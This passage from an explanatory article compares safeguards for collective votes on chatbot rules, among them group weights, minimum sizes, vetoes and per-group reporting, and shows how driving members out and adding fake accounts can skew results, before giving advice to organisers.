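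| Protection | Result after 16 members of B leave | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group weights (A 75%, B 25%) | 74% support, as before | A group loses influence because its members left, or gains it because fakes joined | Four people now speak for 20, and one changed vote moves the total by six points |
| Minimum group size (ten members) | No valid result | Organisers announce a consensus after a group has almost disappeared | An attacker can cancel the vote by driving out 11 people |
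| Veto (more than half of each group must agree) | Blocked, with 25% support in B | A majority overrides a group's opposition | A few people, real or fake, can block a rule that nearly everyone wants |
| Results by group | A: 54 of 60; B: 1 of 4, down from 20 | A single total hides the opposition or the departures | It settles nothing, and tiny groups may give away individual votes |

The Computational Democracy Project designed the Polis score so that one small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring well. Remesh, another discussion platform, usually fixes the groups in advance and scores each statement by its lowest approval rate among them. In the example, that rate is 25% both before and after the threats, so the attacker gains nothing from the departures.

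Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a gentler version for training models, a floor below which no person's or group's welfare may fall. The developer then chooses the model with the highest average welfare among those that meet the floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. In their test on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, every method without a floor left some people worse off than random choice would have. Raising the floor protected them but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for that drop. Some of them may be the people the floor is meant to protect, but a fake participant who claimed extreme preferences would look the same.

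Threats and fake accounts are also more effective together. An attacker would need 11 fake members to lift B's veto if all 20 of its members were present, but only three if four were left. Fixed weights have the same weakness, since adding 16 fake supporters to the shrunken group would raise total support from 74% to 89%. The protections that work best against dropout therefore make the smallest groups the easiest to infiltrate.

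Organisers should record who belongs to which group before voting starts, because if software redraws the groups afterwards, a group whose members have dropped out can disappear. The groups have to suit the question, since neither religion nor age will capture every disagreement about a chatbot. Giving each group a fixed weight and reporting results by group are sensible defaults. A veto is easiest to justify on rules that mainly affect the group holding it, such as the rule on jokes about a religious minority. If a group falls below its minimum size, the organisers should postpone the decision and try to recruit more of its members rather than cancel the vote, which would reward an attacker who wanted to keep the old rules.

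Identity checks matter most in the smallest groups, where a few fake members can decide the result, but the checks can also drive away real members. An independent guarantor could check members in person and report only how many are genuine. This would be slower than using a website, but is probably worth it for a group of 20.
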